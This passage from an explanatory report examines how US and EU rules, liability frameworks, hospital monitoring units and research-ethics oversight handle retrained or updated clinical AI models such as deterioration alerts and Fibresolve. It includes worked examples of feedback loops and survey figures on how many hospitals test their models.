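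The FDA addresses rollback in one appendix question, on whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update". It does not specify what should trigger a rollback or how long the company should keep the old version ready. Two other questions in the appendix could matter as much to a hospital: whether users can decline an update, and whether the company will rerun past patients' data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences. A company prepared to rerun this data could also use the process to find patients whom a faulty version had missed.

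### Feedback loops

The December 2024 guidance has no passage on feedback loops. The closest the FDA comes is to ask whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. A copied label creates a positive correlation. For example, if a false sepsis alert leads a doctor to record sepsis, the model and the record are wrong about the same patient. The question doesn't help with prevented outcomes, because the record is then correct.

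The FDA also recommends describing how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that tests reflect current patients and care. This helps with dataset shift, but it could increase the alert's influence on the test data, because the oldest records may be the only ones that the alert has not affected.

A retrained alert could meet criteria like those in the intensive care example and still harm patients. Take the earlier case in which treatment prevents 180 of 200 expected deteriorations in one half of the 1,350 flagged patients but only 20 of 200 in the other, so the retrained model flags only the second half. If the company tests both versions on records from a similar year with the original alert in use, it gets these results:

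| | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deteriorations caught, out of 300 | 200 (66.7%) | 180 (60.0%) |
| Apparent false alerts | 1,150 | 495 |
| Sensitivity among the 500 who would deteriorate without alerts | 80% | 40% |
| Deteriorations per year with this version in use | 300 | 480 |

False alerts seem to fall by more than half. Recorded sensitivity falls by 6.7 points, and the true loss on this measure is unlikely to exceed about nine points. With a ten-point margin, the company could release the new version under its plan, and 180 more patients a year would deteriorate. A five-point margin would block this version, but only because the measured loss happens to exceed five points.

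Reviewers can ask for more than the guidance lists, so they might notice the problem. A company could also write a safeguard into its protocol, such as correcting measured accuracy for the effect of treatment or testing the model on patients whose alerts a hospital withheld. But the FDA doesn't specifically ask for either safeguard.

### Fibresolve, a plan in use

Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The disease is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related ones, and some patients need a surgical biopsy. In 2024, the FDA authorized the first version of Fibresolve along with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed the second version under that plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom are IMVARIA employees, describe it in *Paired Validation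 of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can forcefully breathe out). The software combines the two networks' results, or uses the first version alone if any of the additional inputs is missing. A plan can therefore cover a substantial redesign as well as retraining on newer records.

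The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. These patients had also provided the main evidence for the first version. The protocol required the second version to be no more than ten percentage points worse in either sensitivity or specificity.

| | First version | Second version | Difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
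| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed. The two versions agreed on 290 patients, and the figures imply that the second was right about eight of the other ten. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The results are good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse, but weak evidence that the update improved it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and note that it was not statistically significant. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

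Both versions were tested on the same patients, so an easier test can't explain the result. But this also means the company already knew how its first version had performed on them. None of these patients were in the training data. Their records came from two US centers between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't show how the software performs with current scanners and patients.

The ten-point margin is also generous. The team based it on the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first version's performance, so a less precise test of that version can justify a wider margin. A ten-point loss in the deterioration alert would mean 50 more missed patients a year.

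### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few companies use the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, they found 43 with plans (5.4%). They then looked for four elements in the available information about each plan:

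| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the company will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

A plan may contain elements that are missing from the public documents, since the FDA reviews far more than it publishes. Of the plans that gave a notification method, 70% listed a change to the label or instructions, and only 33% listed a notice in the software itself, which a nurse would be more likely to see.

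*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found plans for 34 of 870 radiology AI devices (3.9%) listed through April 2026. That share understates recent use, because the 870 include devices that the FDA cleared long before the plans existed. Of the 34, 22 were cleared in 2025. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, and the researchers resolved the difference by hand.

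They also scored each plan's public documentation from 0 to 8. Scores covered the full range and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. A hospital could therefore learn that a company might retrain its model, but not what would prompt the retraining.

The FDA's recommendations partly explain these gaps. The agency recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Its list does not include monitoring or retraining triggers, and companies can withhold trade secrets. The preprint proposes that the FDA require standardized reporting of these controls before it authorizes a plan. Until then, a hospital could ask for the missing details in its purchasing contract.

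### Planned changes in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a similar idea. Medical AI usually falls into its high-risk category if it needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Three provisions of the act deal with later changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
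- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.
- Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops.

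Article 15(4) therefore covers a problem that the FDA's guidance leaves out. Its wording fits copied labels well, because a false alert can become a false diagnosis in the training data. It applies less clearly to prevented outcomes. The pneumonia patient's alert may have been correct and unbiased, but training on her good recovery could introduce errors into the next version.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which doesn't provide for such plans. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that an update may count as a significant change under that law and require a new assessment. Many manufacturers avoid the cost by selling a model that doesn't change. An exemption under the AI Act alone may not help them, since the same update could still need assessment under the Medical Device Regulation.

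In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device regulation. The legislature was still considering the proposal in late August 2026. In July, lawmakers adopted a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit those requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection. European manufacturers therefore can't yet be sure which rules will govern a planned update.

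### Generative AI and monitoring after release

The plans depend on a company being able to specify and test changes, which is much harder with generative AI because a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of answers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. In March, the agency had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI breakthrough designation, which offers a faster review but does not permit sale.

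In her slides on mental health devices, Guerrieri asks how specific the planned changes to a generative model can be, what limits automatic updates would need, and how labels can keep up with those updates. Abou Mrad and colleagues noted that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices also leaves open what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge would need.

A company may not control when its product changes, because many medical tools run on a general-purpose model from another developer. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that this developer may retrain the model and alter its clinical behavior without the hospital doing anything. The device company can't list such changes in advance if it doesn't know about them. It would need a contract that keeps the model version fixed or guarantees notice and time for testing.

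These difficulties make monitoring after release more important, and the FDA's powers in this area are in dispute. In draft guidance from 2025, the agency recommended that companies have a plan for monitoring performance. That September, it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including which data to collect, what should trigger a response and how users' behavior affects the results.

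Some who want change say current law fits AI devices poorly. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify any new powers it needs. Congress later told the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. Others say existing powers are adequate, and some have sought less review before sale. The FDA recently denied a petition to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review. On the radiology preprint's interpretation, the denial confirms that the agency prefers to manage later changes through the plans.

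Monitoring rules and change plans address different failures. A plan governs how a company may update a model, but the company can comply without ever updating it. If the deterioration alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% because patients had changed, the plan would allow the company to fix the model but might not require it to.

### Changes that a company can't foresee

The main argument for the plans is that they make improvements available sooner while still limiting what a company can change. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that an update could previously take years to reach an authorized product, although they don't measure how much time Fibresolve's plan saved. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. They found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so an unidentified barrier other than inexperience may be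 discouraging the rest.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that they cover only changes a company can anticipate when it applies. They say companies often can't anticipate how innovative AI will change, and that the plans can't accommodate a model that keeps adapting in open-ended ways. They add that American experience shows how much the plans' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

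This objection is weaker than it appears for a ward alert, because the company has to foresee the type of change but not its cause. A company writing a plan in 2018 could not have listed COVID-19, but it could have planned to recalibrate its sepsis model whenever predicted and observed risks differed by a set amount, whatever the reason. Adding a new test for the virus as an input would have been harder to plan, and using the model to predict a different disease would have needed a new submission.

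Even a suitable plan would not have solved the problem at Michigan in April 2020. The hospital would not have had to wait for the FDA, but it would still have had to wait for data from new patients. It did not need a plan to switch off the alerts.

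## Responsibility for models that hospitals build or retrain

A change control plan covers only the company that obtained it, but many hospitals run models that their own staff built or adapted. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 55% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had self-developed models. They think most self-developed AI is modified commercial products, so the share of hospitals that build models from scratch is probably lower. Responsibility for a modified product is harder to assign because neither the vendor nor the hospital made the whole model.

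### Which models the FDA reviews

Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, not on who wrote it. A program meant to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device even if a hospital built it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support, provided that the software meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
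- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A bedside score that shows the nurse each measurement and the points it adds might meet all four, but a neural network that shows only "22%" would have trouble meeting the last one. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific condition or supported time-critical decisions. In its 2026 revision, the agency relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The deterioration alert probably gains little from that change, because a nurse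 with minutes to act can hardly review how a neural network reached its score. Price (2026) calls the boundary between exempt software and devices "complex, contested, and changing" in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, a Columbia law review article.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) told the US health department that some companies design tools to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims. The Reason Foundation, which favors a narrower role for the FDA, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that uncertainty also deters hospitals, because they can't tell which features will make a tool a medical device or who will then have to validate it and report its failures.

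The law is even less clear for models that hospitals build themselves. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice don't have to register with the FDA, but it is uncertain whether this exemption covers a hospital's data team. In practice, a hospital can use a model on its wards without the FDA knowing it exists.

Tools inside electronic record systems have no blanket exemption, but many reach hospitals as features of a product the hospital already owns. A 2024 federal rule requires vendors of certified record systems to disclose how they trained and tested the AI in them. In December 2025, the Trump administration proposed rolling back parts of that rule. In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego argues that hospitals lack these basic facts. Dozens of sepsis models are on the market, and a hospital can't easily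 find out which use antibiotic orders as an input, as Epic's first model did.

### What FDA review and reporting miss

The FDA had authorized more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, but authorization is little evidence of how a device will perform at a particular hospital. Price cites a study of 903 of these devices, which found that results were reported by sex for fewer than a third and by age for fewer than a quarter. The 510(k) process often requires no clinical trial, and because each product only has to be equivalent to an earlier one, small differences can accumulate, as in bio-creep. In one chain Price describes, software that looked for abnormal breast tissue on MRI scans served as the precedent for software that looks for abnormal brain tissue on CT scans.

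After a device is on the market, the FDA relies heavily on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of device reports. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Price cites a study of AI devices in which five products accounted for 98% of reports from 2010 to 2023, and most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction".

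Even perfect reporting of this kind would miss a gradual decline in accuracy. Each patient the deterioration alert missed would look like one who became ill despite ordinary care, so nobody would have reason to blame the software. Only someone who compared many patients' scores with their outcomes would see the pattern, and the hospital is usually best placed to do that.

### Who answers for a retrained model

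Suppose a vendor sells the deterioration alert with a sensitivity of 80%. The hospital retrains it, and the new version catches 64% of deteriorating patients who speak little English. One of these patients dies after the alert misses her. Her family could blame the vendor's original design, the hospital's retraining and testing, or the doctor who trusted the absence of an alert.

*Beyond the Algorithm*, a CPI article on the law firm ArentFox Schiff's website, lists liability for adaptive algorithms among the unresolved questions in American law. FDA rules define a "remanufacturer" as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. A hospital that retrains a model could fit that definition, which would give it some of a manufacturer's duties.

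In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Under the proposal, each party would answer for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms through which a vendor can shift the cost of lawsuits to its customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in sharing liability.

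Other provider groups want developers to take more of the responsibility, and Vaidya (2026) describes their lobbying of the FDA in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument is persuasive for a product used as delivered, but much less so for a locally retrained version that the vendor has never seen. A contract could require the hospital to send the vendor each new version's test results, or to get the vendor's approval before retraining.

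The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider. The invented hospital might need a year of logs to investigate an annual update, so six months would be too short.

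Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The original provider then gives up that role for the modified system, but generally has to supply the information and technical access that the new one needs. The outcome for a retrained alert therefore depends on what the vendor planned:

| What the hospital does | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| Changes the alert threshold within the vendor's instructions | Vendor |
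| Retrains the model by a method the vendor included in its first assessment | Vendor |
| Retrains the model in an unplanned way that affects its compliance | Hospital |
| Builds its own model and puts it into service | Hospital |

EU device law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without an outside assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital-built model that needs no such assessment may therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, even after they take effect in 2028.

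### Hospital units for AI quality improvement

In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up "AI-QI units" to monitor and maintain clinical AI. Hospitals already have teams that track infections and surgical complications, but individual departments usually lead that work. Feng and colleagues want the AI units to span departments, because no single clinical department has all the necessary skills. A biostatistics or epidemiology department could host the unit, or a hospital could create a department of clinical AI.

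The unit would need statisticians, machine learning specialists, and people who understand the hospital's data and the clinicians' routines. The IT department would build the data feeds and display each model's current performance on clinicians' screens. The unit's main duties would be to:

- monitor each model and tell its users how well it is working
- follow changes in hospital policy that might affect a model, for instance by joining staff mailing lists
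- investigate alarms with clinicians, IT staff and the developer
- revise a model, or suspend it if its performance has fallen substantially

Feng and colleagues recommend investigating a drop in performance with a fishbone diagram, a standard tool in quality improvement. The drop goes at the fish's head, and each bone shows a group of possible causes, such as new patients, new equipment or a new treatment guideline. The diagram helps a team check for a broken data feed before retraining the model.

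Feng and colleagues describe three ways to divide the work between a hospital and a vendor. If the vendor does everything, it can learn from many hospitals, but it also judges its own product. A hospital that does everything itself can choose the measures that matter to its patients, but it has only its own data. They expect most hospitals to share the work, making local adjustments themselves and leaving the vendor to make larger updates that need data from many sites.

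One proposal is to have an independent body do the monitoring, to avoid conflicts of interest. A hospital that builds its own models has the same conflict as a vendor, because its monitoring unit may have to suspend a model that colleagues spent years developing. The unit would be more independent if it reported to the hospital's chief quality officer instead of the head of the data team.

Feng and colleagues also want hospital units to share their findings with regulators, who could suspend a model's license if it was drifting at several sites. This would help with commercial devices, but models that hospitals build themselves have no license to suspend, so the main safeguard is the hospital's own power to stop using them.

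### How many hospitals test their models

Most hospitals that use predictive models test at least some of them on their own patients, according to 2024 figures that Healthcare Dive reports from a brief by ASTP, the federal health technology office. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) counts only hospitals that tested most or all of their models this way, and it covers a slightly different group of hospitals.

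| Practice | Hospitals that report it | Hospitals that do it for most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing accuracy | 82% | 65.6% |
| Testing for bias | 74% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 79% | 53.3% |

In Everson and colleagues' analysis, 46.7% of hospitals using models did all three for most or all of them, and 32.6% did none of the three that consistently. About half the hospitals that received the survey answered it, and they reported their own practices. "Monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly control chart to a single check after launch. The published figures also don't show whether hospitals accounted for the effect of alerts on outcomes, so a hospital could be counted as monitoring its models even if it treated prevented deteriorations as false alarms.

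Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test AI locally. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, summarizes an analysis of the previous year's survey. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The researchers suggested that other hospitals might skip it because of cost, a lack of technical skill or a belief that it wasn't required.

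Even when hospitals test their models, responsibility can be spread across several groups. In ASTP's brief (2025), three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Shared accountability brings in more expertise, but it can leave nobody with clear authority to switch off a failing alert at night.

Price cites a 2017 estimate that validating an existing kidney model at a new site and fitting it into clinical routines cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop the model. Spread over a year's admissions, $90,000 would be $9 per admission at the invented hospital and $90 at a rural hospital with 1,000 admissions. The rural hospital would also have far fewer outcomes with which to test the model.

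Routine monitoring can take much less work once someone has built the tools. Mayo Clinic's twice-weekly chart reviews take minutes, not counting the time spent investigating problems and collecting outcomes. Insurers rarely pay for any of this work. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programs, could tie payment for AI to reports on how well it performs. That would give hospitals money and a reason to monitor, but a small hospital might still need outside help to produce the reports.

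### Accreditation guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
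- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The guidance applies to AI whether or not the FDA has reviewed it, so it covers models that hospitals build themselves. But it is voluntary, and a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The two organizations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

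There appears to be no published count of hospitals that have adopted the guidance. The most recent national hospital survey ran from April to October 2025, so most of its answers probably came too early to show an effect. CHAI has also dropped its plan for a national network of laboratories that would have tested models and monitored them after release (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). The laboratories could have helped small hospitals most, since they can't easily do the testing themselves.

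Since May 2025, a federal rule has explicitly applied the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination to clinical AI, as the online handbook *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* explains. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk that their decision tools discriminate. An update that made a model miss more deteriorating patients who speak little English could therefore create a legal problem even if it improved average accuracy.

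### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centers

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. These centers combine a teaching hospital with a medical school and often have their own data scientists. Gottlieb wants Congress to regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarizes his 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

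A separate framework has practical advantages. A model that serves one hospital earns no sales revenue to pay for an FDA application, and the hospital may want to change it every few months. The hospital also holds the outcome data that a regulator would need. Lawmakers could require the hospital to register each model, test new versions on sequestered data and report failures, without requiring clearance for every update.

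The opposing view is that patients need the same protection whoever built the model. UC San Diego called for a unified approach to health AI from record vendors, AI companies and researchers, though it was responding to the White House, not Gottlieb. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) says the 2025 JAMA report recommended expanding the FDA's oversight. Lighter rules could also encourage companies to develop products inside partner hospitals and seek FDA clearance only when ready to sell them.

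The proposal may also be too narrow. By Everson and colleagues' figures, about 37% of hospitals used self-developed predictive models in 2024, but only 6% of all hospitals were major teaching hospitals. Even if every major teaching hospital built models, they would make up only about a sixth of the hospitals using self-developed ones. Some of the others may use models from an academic center in the same health system, so the rules would have to define how widely a model can be shared before it becomes a commercial product.

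Gottlieb has long favored lighter regulation of decision support. In 2025, he asked the FDA to return to an earlier interpretation of the Cures Act that would exempt more software. MedTech Dive noted at the time that he was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the boards of Tempus AI and the gene-sequencing company Illumina. These ties are a reason to look for support from people without a financial interest, though they don't make the argument wrong.

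In a letter to the health department, UC Health (2026), the University of California's hospital system, proposed regulatory "sandboxes", where organizations can try new technology under relaxed rules and close supervision. A sandbox could show whether hospital-built models are safe under lighter rules before Congress made those rules permanent.

### Sharing what works, and Epic's Cosmos

Price argues that hospitals should share what goes well, whereas most proposals for monitoring aim to catch failures. Safety systems aren't designed to record that a model works unusually well for one group of patients, or that nurses at one hospital have found a better way to respond to alerts, but other hospitals could learn from both. Price also sees AI as a way to complete the last step of a learning health system, which is using new knowledge to change care, because an updated model can put a finding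 into practice without retraining every clinician.

Price's main example is Cosmos, run by Epic. It collects records from participating health systems, removes identifying information, and uses data from similar patients to predict outcomes, which clinicians see in the patient's electronic record. Only Epic customers who contribute data can use Cosmos. Price adds that the shared data may also help Epic improve its other models, though little public information exists about how the product works.

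Pooling data would solve some of the invented hospital's problems. The hospital would need five years to collect enough cases to test an update on patients who speak little English, but 20 similar hospitals could do it in three months. But pooling would not remove feedback loops. If all 20 hospitals ran the same alert, every hospital's records would be missing deteriorations that treatment prompted by the alert had prevented.

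Price objects that one company controls Cosmos. He wants the FDA to include positive findings in any new reporting system, and he argues that hospitals and vendors shouldn't treat performance data as private property. Companies may invest less in improvements if competitors can copy them, but Price thinks this risk is small because hospitals improve their routines mainly to give better care, and changing a routine costs much less than inventing a device. His argument is stronger for hospitals than for vendors, whose income depends on having a better product than their rivals.

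He rejects the most extreme form of learning, in which a hospital's language model would learn from new records every day. The changes would take effect without validation, and chance patterns in the data could cause the model to make errors.

### When retraining becomes research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that retrains its alert only to improve its own care is usually not doing research by this definition, so it needs neither patients' consent nor approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research ethics.

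The definition depends on purpose, which can lead to odd results. In the earlier example, an ordinary retraining switched off a successful alert and caused 200 more deteriorations in a year, yet no ethics board would have had to review it. A researcher who wanted to publish an analysis of the same hospital's old records would have to consult the board, even though the analysis could not change anyone's treatment.

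Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues made this criticism more broadly in 2013, in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*. They argued that the line between research and treatment was a poor guide to which activities need oversight, and proposed seven obligations instead. These include respecting patients, giving each one the best care, avoiding unnecessary burdens and reducing health inequalities. Health professionals and institutions would have a duty to learn continuously from care and, more controversially, patients would have a duty to contribute to that learning.

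Faden, Kass and Tom Beauchamp later argued that some low-risk studies comparing accepted treatments could go ahead without the usual written consent. Scott Kim and Franklin Miller replied in 2014 that patients should still have a choice, but that doctors could ask for consent verbally during an ordinary visit. That approach suits a comparison of two blood pressure drugs, but it is hard to apply to an alert that scores every patient through the night. Patients who declined would also still receive care from nurses whose habits the alert had shaped.

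For the deterioration alert, the current US rules would probably work like this:

| Activity | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on past records for the hospital's own use | Routine improvement, no consent |
| Publishing a study of past records | Research, often exempt from full review and consent |
| Releasing a new version to a few wards first to catch faults | Routine improvement |
| Randomly assigning patients to versions to publish which is better | Research, with consent or a waiver from the board |
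| Withholding alerts at random | Usually research, with much closer review |

The University of California, Davis, provides a real case of the second kind. Its health system built a model to predict which patients will need a hospital admission or emergency visit within a year, and researchers then checked the predictions for bias by race, gender and location. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, the university's review board exempted the study from review and informed consent.

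The last row is the hardest case because a hospital might withhold alerts only to keep its own model accurate, with no plan to publish. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality improvement normally allows only minor variations on standard care. Withholding a useful warning from a patient who may be deteriorating is more than a minor variation. If the FDA regards the alert as a device, its separate rules for device studies may also apply.

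Asking a board to approve every retrained version would be slow and might discourage useful updates. A hospital could instead ask the board to review the updating policy once, including the tests each version must pass and the limits on what can change. The policy could require a new review before the hospital withheld alerts, extended the model to a different group of patients or gave records to a vendor. Patients would learn about the policy from a general notice. That gives them less control than consent would, but asking for consent could bias the training data, just as relying on volunteers would bias a holdout group.
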